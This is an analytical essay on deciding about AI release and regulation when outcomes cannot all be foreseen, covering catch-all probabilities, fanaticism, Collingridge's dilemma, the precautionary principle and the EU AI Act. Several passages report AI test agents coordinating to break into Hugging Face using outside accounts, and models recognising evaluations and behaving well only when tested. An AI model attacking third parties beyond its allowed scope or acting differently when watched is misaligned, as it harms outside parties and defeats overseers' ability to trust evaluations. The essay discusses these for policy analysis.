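
The rule is often sensible. By discovering that the landlord might sell, the tenant learns nothing about whether the neighbours in a new flat will be noisy, so the odds on noisy neighbours should not change.

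Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You think they are probably having an affair, though they might just be close friends. Then somebody suggests that they are planning your surprise birthday party. Thinking of the party should make an affair less likely compared with friendship, because it explains the lie innocently, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds between the two fixed.

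The objection also applies to refinement, where someone only splits up possibilities they had already considered. For example, a filmgoer is wondering whether a foreign-language cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the film's language might be easy or hard. The filmgoer expects the owner to choose something easy and associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

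A defender of the rule could say that these people first add the new possibility while keeping the old odds, and then learn something that changes the odds. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps for anyone to learn from, so the only reason to add the extra step is to save the rule. Their reply seems right. They accept a restricted version of the rule, for cases in which the new possibility has no bearing on the relative odds of the old ones.

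That restriction excludes some of the most important AI cases. Before July 2026, a test planner might reasonably have thought a minor intrusion by one AI agent far more likely than a large coordinated attack. Once the planner realised that supposedly isolated agents could find ways to communicate, they should have changed the relative odds of those two events as well as adding a new possibility.

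### Expecting a surprise without knowing what it is

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after someone has thought of the missing outcome. Before then, a decision-maker who suspects that something is missing can add a column marked "something not on this list", which philosophers call a catch-all.

Some philosophers take the catch-all to cover every other way the world could be. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can reason with such a catch-all, since it would require some grasp of all the possibilities that, by assumption, the person can't describe. Their more modest "subjective catch-all" stands for a broad class of possibilities that the person thinks they may have left out and might later be able to describe. People do something similar in everyday choices. Someone choosing between cycling and driving to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without distinguishing a collision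 from a flock of swooping magpies.

People can expect a surprise without knowing what it will be because they know where surprises tend to happen. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at whether the action is new, whether the situation is unusually complex, and whether it resembles earlier situations in which people missed something. Surprises can also be welcome. People go to an arts festival partly to discover artists they have never heard of, and they can easily compare that prospect with an evening at home.

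A person who expects to learn of new possibilities should keep their present beliefs and preferences in line with those they expect to have afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone planning a trip to the beach who gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some other weather they can't think of 0.2. If they expect to find the other weather more likely than that once they think of it, they should raise the figure now. If they predict that they will then prefer to stay at home, they have a reason to prefer it already. The principle assumes that nothing else about the person changes in the meantime, and it doesn't determine what the probabilities should be. But it does imply that it is inconsistent for a company to expect to discover serious problems after a launch and leave those problems out of its decision to launch.

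Steele and Stefánsson apply the catch-all to solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policy-maker might list some, such as severe smog, but not know what else would come with the smog. They might also suspect that something quite different from anything on the list could happen.

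Even if this policy-maker would favour going ahead under every outcome on the list, they could still decline if the last column is bad enough and likely enough to outweigh the rest. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this caution is consistent with maximising expected utility, because the policy-maker is using the usual formula with one more column. The policy-maker might fill in that column by noting that unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. Steele and Stefánsson leave open the hard question of whether the column is bad enough to rule out solar radiation management.

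### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system, and that releasing it is worth +5 on average over every outcome on the company's list, while not releasing it is worth 0. If there is also a chance *p* of an unlisted outcome that would subtract 1,000, the expected value of releasing the system is 5 − 1,000*p*.

| Chance of the unlisted outcome | Expected value of release |
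|---|---|
| 0 | +5 |
| 0.1% | +4 |
| 0.5% | 0 |
| 1% | −5 |
| 2% | −15 |

The decision changes when *p* passes 0.5%. Everything the company knows in detail goes into the +5, but the decision depends on whether an outcome it can't describe has a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

The obvious source for that number is the record of past surprises. Steele and Stefánsson cite the economists Grant and Quiggin, who base the probability of the catch-all on a person's past experience of missing things. If one in 200 comparable releases had led to a disaster that nobody had listed, the company could start from 0.5%.

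Only a long record like this could settle the question. Suppose the company finds 200 comparable releases and no disasters. If the true chance of disaster were 1%, twice the level at which the decision changes, a clean run of 200 would still happen about 13% of the time. To make a true chance of 0.5% hard to believe, the company would need about 600 clean releases, a run that would happen less than one time in 20 at that rate. The releases would also have to be alike, but each new AI model differs from the last in ways that might matter.

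Economists can also work out the number from people's choices. Karni and Vierø (2014) developed a theory in which decision-makers attach both a likelihood and a value to consequences that they can't yet imagine. If the company refuses to release the system even though every listed outcome favours release, an economist can infer how much it fears the unlisted ones. But this doesn't show whether the fear is justified, which is what the company wants to know.

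The loss of 1,000 is as much of a guess as the probability. If the loss were 10,000, the decision would change at a probability of 0.05% instead of 0.5%. The example is therefore more useful for showing what the company's decision depends on than for making it. If the loss is 1,000, an executive who wants to go ahead has to believe that *p* is below 0.5%, and colleagues can ask for the reasons behind that belief.

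A fair reply is that unlisted benefits count too. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative. The decision-makers did not consider climate change, so they missed one of the best reasons for their choice. If the AI system also has a chance *q* of an unlisted benefit worth 1,000, the expected value of releasing it becomes 5 − 1,000*p* + 1,000*q*. The decision now changes only if the chance of the harm exceeds the chance of the benefit by more than half a percentage point. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 0.8%, the company should release the system.

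Outcomes nobody has thought of may be benefits as well as harms, so they are a reason for caution only if the harms differ from the benefits in some relevant way. One difference is that a company that waits can often still get the benefit later, while a company that goes ahead may be unable to undo the harm. Another is that a complicated society has more ways to get worse by accident than to improve by accident. The first seems to be the stronger reason for caution, but it doesn't support waiting when the benefit is urgent, such as a treatment for people who are dying now.

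### Tiny chances of vast harm

If the unlisted outcome would subtract a billion instead of 1,000, any chance above 1 in 200 million would reverse the decision. No company could show that the chance was lower than that, so on these numbers nobody should release anything. An equally speculative chance of gaining a billion would oblige companies to release almost everything.

Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide a choice. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reviews two ways of avoiding fanaticism, and neither works very well.

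One approach is to ignore any probability below some limit. The limit is hard to choose, and the result depends on how people divide up the outcomes. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, a planner would have to consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of "a serious accident", but could ignore the same danger after splitting it into 1,000 different accidents, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

The other option is to cap how much value or harm can count. This makes sense for money, since few people would swap a certain $1 million for a tiny chance of a larger sum, however large. It makes less sense for lives, because saving a third person is not worth less when a rescuer has already saved two others.

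Even fanaticism has a good argument in its favor. Suppose we must choose between two schemes for a million people. The first will certainly benefit one of them, picked at random. The second has a one in a million chance of benefiting all of them, each by slightly more. Every person has the same chance of benefiting under both schemes and would get more under the second, so everyone has a reason to prefer it. But choosing it means giving up a certain good for a one in a million chance of a huge one. Against fanaticism, the encyclopedia describes proofs that fanatics must value some gambles more than any prize those gambles could yield, and will sometimes give something up to avoid information.

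Philosophers have not settled this, but most of the argument over AI doesn't depend on it. The chances of catastrophe that experts gave in the Delphi study were too large to raise this problem, and so is the 0.5% in the worked example. A critic who compares concern about AI to Pascal's wager first has to show that the real chance is very small. It is reasonable to give little weight to a figure such as 1 in 200 million for an outcome that nobody has described, because no evidence could distinguish it from a figure a thousand times higher or lower.

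### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that people can even tell whether the unlisted effects of an action are good or bad on balance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Lenman developed this objection at length in 2000. It applies most directly to utilitarianism and other theories that give full weight to distant consequences. Lenman argued that small actions have lasting effects because they change which people are later born, and therefore everything those people and their descendants do. If the unforeseeable effects are so much larger than the foreseeable ones, people seem to have no idea what they ought to do.

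The natural answer is that effects nobody can foresee cancel out. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone picking up a pen with the left hand or the right. Through a long chain of causes, one choice might lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years than the other. The person has no evidence about which choice that is, so they can treat the two possibilities as equally likely and ignore typhoons when choosing. Lenman was sceptical of this reasoning, because rules for assigning equal probabilities to things one knows nothing about are notoriously hard to state.

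Hilary Greaves defended it in 2016 for cases like the pen, which she called simple cluelessness. She argued that the serious problem is complex cluelessness, where there is evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. A developer deciding whether to publish a capable model is often in this position. The model could help programmers fix software flaws and help criminals exploit them, and over decades it could change how the whole industry develops. The developer can't assume that these considerations cancel out just because nobody knows how to weigh them.

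One way to represent this is with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If the company in the worked example can say only that *p* lies between 0.1% and 2%, the expected value of release lies between +4 and −15. Philosophers disagree about what to do next. On one view, there is no fact about which option is right. A more permissive view allows any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, so the company may either release or not. Others would give extra weight to the less favourable figures, in which case the company should not release. This gives a definite answer, but the rule is the source of the caution, not the evidence.

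Limited awareness makes cluelessness worse. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Robert Nozick, neolithic people trying to work out how their actions would affect the twenty-first century could not even have asked the right questions.

For AI, the objection that some effects can't be foreseen is strongest when the argument for a decision depends on the far future. It is much weaker against a judgement that a laboratory should isolate a dangerous test, because people have good evidence about what happens in the following weeks. Doing nothing also has unforeseeable effects, so the objection can't be a reason for or against any particular release.

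### Rules that need fewer numbers

Because the probabilities are so hard to find, some people prefer a rule that doesn't need them. The simplest is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome of releasing the system is 5 − 1,000 = −995 and the worst outcome of holding it back is 0, so under maximin the company should hold it back, however small *p* is.

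That answer depends on the 0 assigned to inaction, but inaction has a worst case too. A system that the company holds back might have given early warning of an epidemic, or a careless rival might release a more dangerous one in its place. A government that rejects solar radiation management could face warming much worse than it expects. Once "something not on this list" appears in both rows, with no limit on how bad it could be, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

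Another approach is to choose a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many different scenarios even if it is not the best in any of them. A town might choose a sea wall that holds under every projection of sea level rather than a cheaper one that is ideal for the middle projection but fails under the highest. Planners often build scenarios by combining extreme values of a few important factors, as climate researchers have done with population growth and technological change. Computer models can also generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and group them into a manageable number. Steele and Stefánsson see this work as a way to cover the possibilities so well that later surprises only fill in details and do not change how the options rank.

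However, people who missed a column in the table are likely to miss it again when they write the scenarios. If OpenAI had varied how skilled its models were and how well the test environment contained them, it could have produced thousands of scenarios without one in which the AI agents worked together. The encyclopedia raises the related doubt that people may be as clueless about which decision procedure works well as about the decision itself. They can learn from experience about short-term results, but they have hardly any experience to learn from for effects a century away. A procedure they will use many times is also easier to judge than one they will use once.

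The remaining approach is to keep options open by choosing steps that can be stopped or reversed. This suits limited awareness better than the others, because the decision-maker only needs to know that there may be a surprise, not what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson cite the economist Evan Piermont's work on how to recognise people who expect to think of new possibilities. Such people will pay to postpone a choice, even when every plan they can think of is already available.

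The worked example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose *p* is 1%, so that releasing the system outright is worth −5. The company could instead run a trial that costs 1 and has a 90% chance of exposing the harmful outcome, if there is one, before it does any damage. If the trial exposes it, the company cancels the release. The company then has a 99% chance of gaining 5 and a 0.1% chance of losing 995, which is worth about +4, or about +3 after paying for the trial. That is better than either releasing the system outright or abandoning it.

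Postponement leaves people who need the system without it, and an opportunity may pass. Even a small step can be impossible to undo. A few moths can breed, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numerical settings that anyone needs to run it) can't recall the copies. The calculation also assumes that the trial itself is harmless, but OpenAI's test in July 2026 did harm. Being able to stop a trial helps little if staff learn of the harm only afterwards, as happened there.

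## How much evidence should be required before acting?

Keeping options open is easiest while a technology is new, because few people depend on it yet, but that is also when people know least about what it will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's best-known statement of the dilemma, quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

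Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

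Collingridge thought better forecasts could not solve this, so he recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and its damage should be minor and quick to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often reduce this advice to watching for errors. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep several technical options available so that they never rely on just one. On this view, a country with many small power stations can abandon a faulty design more easily than a country with a few enormous ones.

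Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy objects that nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution, let alone the cost of the pollution itself. The mistakes that flexibility guards against may also turn out to be rare or trivial, and a less flexible approach may be reasonable for an urgent problem, such as finding a cure for AIDS. Croy thinks the dilemma is overstated because people can usually predict something. In 1990, for example, they could foresee the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of petrol cars.

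Croy is right that the benefits of flexibility have to outweigh its drawbacks. But some kinds of flexibility have fairly small drawbacks and help with many different mistakes, including ones nobody predicted. OpenAI's current monitoring, for example, would have helped in July 2026 whether or not anyone had foreseen an attack on Hugging Face.

General-purpose AI is at both stages of Collingridge's dilemma at once. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week about three years after ChatGPT's launch, so existing products are already hard to withdraw. Nobody fully knows what the next model will be able to do. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that rivalry between states worsens the dilemma because governments restrict trade and investment in the name of security, which makes it harder for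 them to learn from one another's regulation.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly. If policy-makers act too early, they may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge was mainly concerned with how hard a technology becomes to change. The evidence dilemma would remain even if governments could change AI easily at any time, because they would still not know which changes to make.

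The evidence is slow to arrive for several reasons. Developers keep much of what they know private. Outsiders can't repeat the most important experiments, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Tests before release can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a model may behave well only while developers are testing it.

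Researchers have solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's use in cyberattacks, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A single standard of proof for all AI risks would therefore favour action on the risks that are easiest to study, which may not be the worst ones.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A government facing a suspected danger can act when the danger isn't real (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to act when it is (a false negative). With the same evidence, it can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

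Suppose that ten out of 100 suspected dangers are real. A regulator that requires little evidence acts on nine of the real dangers, but also on 20 harmless activities. A regulator that requires a lot of evidence acts on only four of the real dangers and two harmless activities. If every mistake does one unit of harm, the demanding regulator does better, with a total of 8 units rather than 21. If missing a real danger does 19 units of harm and acting on a harmless activity still does one, the demanding regulator does much worse, with 116 units rather than 39.

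Scientists have good reasons to demand strong evidence before accepting a claim. Other researchers will build on it, and waiting for another study usually does little harm. But when a government waits for more evidence, people remain exposed to the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action on smoking. Green later wrote that scientific proof had never been "the proper basis for legal and political action on social issues".

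The right standard of proof depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so policy sometimes needs as much proof as science, or more. Criminal courts, for example, require very strong evidence because imprisoning an innocent person is such a serious mistake.

### A rule for choosing the threshold

A simple rule follows from this. Suppose a government is considering a protective measure against a danger that is real with probability *p*. If the government acts needlessly, it loses *C*. If it fails to act against a real danger, it ends up worse off by *L* than if it had acted. Correct decisions count as zero.

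| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure | 0 | *C* |
| Do nothing | *L* | 0 |

The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pL*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a measure costs 1 and would prevent 20 worth of damage, the government would be 19 better off for having acted if the danger is real. *C* is then 1 and *L* is 19, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. With *C* still at 1, the threshold would be 50% if *L* were 1, and 1% if *L* were 99.

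Under this rule, any required level of proof also implies a judgment about how bad a needless measure is compared with a missed danger. Someone who wants to be 95% sure before acting is treating the needless measure as 19 times worse. This might be true of a ban on a valuable medicine, but it is hard to believe of a requirement to keep records.

The rule makes several assumptions:

- The measure works. If it would prevent the damage only half the time, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 10%.
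- The government must decide once, with no option of gathering evidence first.
- It doesn't matter who pays. A developer may bear most of *C* and strangers most of *L*, which raises the questions of fairness that expected utility leaves out.
- Someone can put figures on *p*, *C* and *L*. With an open-ended risk, *L* has to cover outcomes that nobody has listed, so it needs something like the catch-all.

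The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI. If *L* is vast, the threshold falls almost to zero and the problem of fanaticism returns. Even for smaller losses, reasonable people could choose figures that give very different thresholds. The rule still shows that a government should not always wait until a danger is more likely than not.

### The precautionary principle

International agreements dealt with this problem long before AI became a concern. Under the precautionary principle, governments may take protective measures when they reasonably suspect harm but cannot yet prove it. The best-known version is in the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The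 declaration is not a treaty, but treaties on climate change and biodiversity contain similar wording. The biodiversity treaty's wording, quoted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Precautionary Approach*, applies to threats of a significant loss of biological diversity.

This principle is narrower than general caution. A cautious driver wears a seat belt because the danger of crashes is well established, and that decision needs no principle about uncertainty. The Rio version only bars governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It doesn't require them to ban anything, and it applies only if the possible damage is serious or irreversible and the measure is worth its cost.

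Some AI developers have already taken precautions without waiting for proof of danger. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The Wingspread Statement, a stronger version of the precautionary principle issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weaker versions but argues that the strong ones are useless. He reads the strong principle as requiring governments to regulate anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation and inaction also create risks, so the principle would forbid them too. For example, banning a new drug protects patients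 from side effects but may leave others to die of the disease.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give an answer because people look at only some of the risks. They notice losses more than gains they never received, tend to assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has attacked an extreme version of the principle that few people hold. On Sachs's account, regulation is the default for an activity that poses a serious threat, and whoever wants to go ahead must show that the activity meets a standard set by the legislature. That standard need not be zero risk, and could even be a cost-benefit test carried out by the company instead of the government.

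Sachs also points out that American law has long worked this way for some products. Companies must satisfy regulators before they sell a new drug, and the Environmental Protection Agency requires more than 100 studies and tests from anyone applying to sell a pesticide. Making companies prove safety gives them a reason to investigate the dangers. For most other chemicals, the law when Sachs was writing required the agency to prove an "unreasonable risk" before restricting them. As a result, nobody had basic toxicity data on the vast majority of chemicals in everyday products.

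This is a good answer to the claim that strong precaution leads to paralysis, since drug companies do sell new drugs. But it succeeds by leaving the hardest decision to the legislature, which must still decide how much risk is acceptable and weigh it against the harm of delay. For AI, that decision would be especially difficult, because a law requiring numerical assurances that developers can't yet give would amount to a ban on new models, while approval under a much weaker standard might mean very little.

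### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper et al.). Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons.

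The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) are "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, but nobody can do this for human extinction. According to Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy-makers should not act on speculative estimates and should avoid committing themselves.

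Narayanan and Kapoor have a good point about the numbers, since even the Delphi study's estimates are too imprecise to show whether a risk is above a 5% threshold. But the lack of a reliable probability does not justify doing nothing. A government that rejects a measure with *C* at 1 and *L* at 19 is acting as if *p* were below 5%, and it has no past data for that figure either. Their argument works better against costly measures that make sense only if catastrophe is likely than against measures that are useful anyway.

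Casper and colleagues argue that demands for more evidence have often served to delay regulation. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, to describe how industries threatened by regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted biased science and told the public that there was not yet enough evidence to act. They also set passages from 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate change beside the Lofgren letter, and invite readers to guess the source of each.

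The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong. In 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. There is much less evidence about AI catastrophes. The danger also turned out to be real in all four cases, so they show the harm done by false negatives but not how often warnings are mistaken. The same is true of the European Environment Agency's study of late responses to early warnings. The first of its twelve lessons, to acknowledge ignorance as well as uncertainty and risk, is sensible, but concluding that governments are generally too slow would require studying false alarms too.

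Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of accidents does not prove a technology is safe. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and they say these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row. They also note that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before detecting it, and that the prediction prompted people to look for it. A government that refused to consider predictions would have less reason to pay for the research that could confirm them.

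More evidence does not always lead to action. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) distinguishes failures to notice a danger from failures to act on a known one. Before a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, scientists broadly agreed that such experiments were not yet safe or justified. But there were no binding rules, and China made the practice a crime only afterwards.

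### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose a way out of the evidence dilemma by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list nutritional information is about process. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules help to produce the missing knowledge.

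They list 15 measures of this kind. Developers might have to register their most advanced models with the government, let independent assessors examine them, and report on how people use them after release. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had adopted one each.

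Without rules that require every developer to assess risks in writing, companies may have good reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue them. Under such rules, careful developers no longer put themselves at a disadvantage, and courts can compare one developer's precautions with another's.

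Many people who want strong evidence before governments restrict AI also want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more to the public, and protect independent researchers who look for flaws in good faith. These researchers now risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some people also recommend that governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular kinds of evidence. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help novices make weapons might still agree on what should happen if a test shows that one can.

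The approach also fits Sunstein's suggestion that the response should match the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. In September 2025 Newsom, who had rejected the earlier bill for lack of evidence, signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, which should produce some evidence.

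The threshold rule helps explain why such measures attract wider support. Suppose a strict control costs 1 and would certainly prevent damage of 20. It is worth adopting if the danger has at least a 5% chance of being real. A reporting rule costs only 0.01 but has a one in ten chance of leading someone to prevent the damage, so its expected benefit if the danger is real is a tenth of 20, or 2. Its threshold is therefore 0.01 divided by 2, or 0.5%. People who put the chance of danger at 1% and people who put it at 10% should both support the reporting rule, although they will disagree about the control.

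The reporting rule has a lower threshold only because it is 100 times cheaper but just ten times less effective. If it were 100 times less effective, the threshold would still be 5%. Casper and colleagues call the downside of having some companies register unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is plausible for a registration form but less so for all 15 measures together. Independent assessments take time and skilled staff, and a good result from a poor test could make people less careful.

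Producing evidence can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could attack software. A law that required more tests like this, without rules for containing the models, could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Governments may also keep asking for reports when they already know enough to act. Deciding in advance how they will respond to a finding makes such delays harder, though a government can always change its mind.

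### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Until the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, people could reasonably call it speculation that AI agents would attack a third party without being told to. A rule requiring developers to isolate and monitor tests of such agents now meets even a high standard of evidence. Bengio and colleagues could not consider the incident because they relied on evidence published before December 2025.

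The incident is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. It had no bearing on whether AI can help people make biological weapons, and nobody died. Staff could stop the agents, so it remains unknown whether an AI system could escape human control for good. OpenAI had also reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, which makes it harder to know how often they would behave this way in ordinary use.

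How far an incident should change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how much more likely the incident would be if AI were going to cause one. If a person previously put the chance at 2% and thinks the incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, their estimate should rise to about 6%, past a 5% threshold. If they think it is almost equally likely either way, their estimate should hardly move. Two people who agree on every fact about the incident can therefore still disagree about what to do next.

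There is also no good estimate of how often such incidents happen. One serious attack in ten similar tests would be alarming, while one in 100,000 might call for little more than better monitoring. Only the developers know how many tests they have run, so the public can't work out the rate until the developers disclose that number along with the failures.

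## Why do rules written for known hazards fit badly, and what fits better?

The rules on lead paint in toys show how ordinary safety regulation works. Regulators name the hazard, lead, and set a limit, which in the United States is 90 parts per million in the paint. A laboratory tests samples before the toy goes on sale. Inspectors later take toys from shops to check that the factory is meeting the limit.

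The method suits lead because lead is predictable. Lead in a toy poisons a child whatever the toy is for. A toy contains as much lead in the laboratory as in a nursery, and the amount doesn't grow after somebody buys it. An AI agent's dangers depend on what people use it for and where, so the method's first step is already difficult.

### Sorting systems by intended use

The European Union's AI Act applies this method to AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's duties cover only "high-risk" systems, and that a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift. Or its provider (the company that puts it on the market) may intend it for one of eight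 listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

An AI agent for office work has no single intended use. A law firm might buy one to analyse leases, but if a lawyer then uses it in a court case, it may be doing something close to weighing evidence for a judge. That could make it high-risk even though nobody has changed the software. It is also unclear whether using an agent to train a company's own staff counts as vocational training.

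Such puzzles are common. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. Lawmakers had not yet settled the final text, so the share may now be lower. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if such uses remained feasible and reasonably foreseeable. However, providers' duties would still depend on uses that somebody could have foreseen.

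The Act also divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems, and deployers. It has no separate role for the maker of a tool that an AI agent starts using during a task, such as a payment service or a code-hosting site. The 2024 text does require a company that supplies tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information it will share. But an AI agent can start using a service whose owner has never heard of the provider. In July 2026 OpenAI's models used accounts on four outside services, and no supply contract would have covered that use.

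Deployers have the lightest duties, although they decide which tools and permissions an AI agent gets. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and may leave some oversight measures to the deployer. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement them.

Amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026 deal with part of this problem. A business that turns someone else's general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider, and the original provider must now give it documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way, so a cautious provider may be able to avoid it.

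The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so the categories have not been properly tested. California and New York avoid the problem by attaching duties to large developers, whatever their models are for. This approach is simpler, but it can miss a small company with a dangerous AI agent.

### Tests that stop measuring what they should

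The next step is to set a limit. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. This requirement makes sense for software that reads X-rays, because doctors can check its answers. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast such software with an AI agent that allocates scarce housing aid. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there is no correct answer to measure it against.

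Where a measure does exist, people start aiming at it, and it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this measurement trap in monetary policy in 1975, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Schools that depend on exam results teach to the exam. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

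Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests deliberately, but Gasser and colleagues argue that an AI model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to, because benchmarks feed directly into the training objective. This is overstated, since a model can learn from a test only if its developer trains it on that test or something similar. But developers sometimes do so by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data, and such leaks make it hard to tell whether a model is capable or has just seen the questions before. Developers also use test scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that are good at tests even when the training data contain no test material.

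A model that recognises a test creates a worse problem than one that has memorised the answers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as it should.

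That figure makes a good result less reassuring, though it doesn't by itself show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The model might have acted the same way regardless, or been just as suspicious during ordinary work. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. If the test catches 90% of unsafe models and every safe model passes, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If most unsafe models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

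Tests can mislead even when no AI system is gaming them, because real conditions differ from test conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

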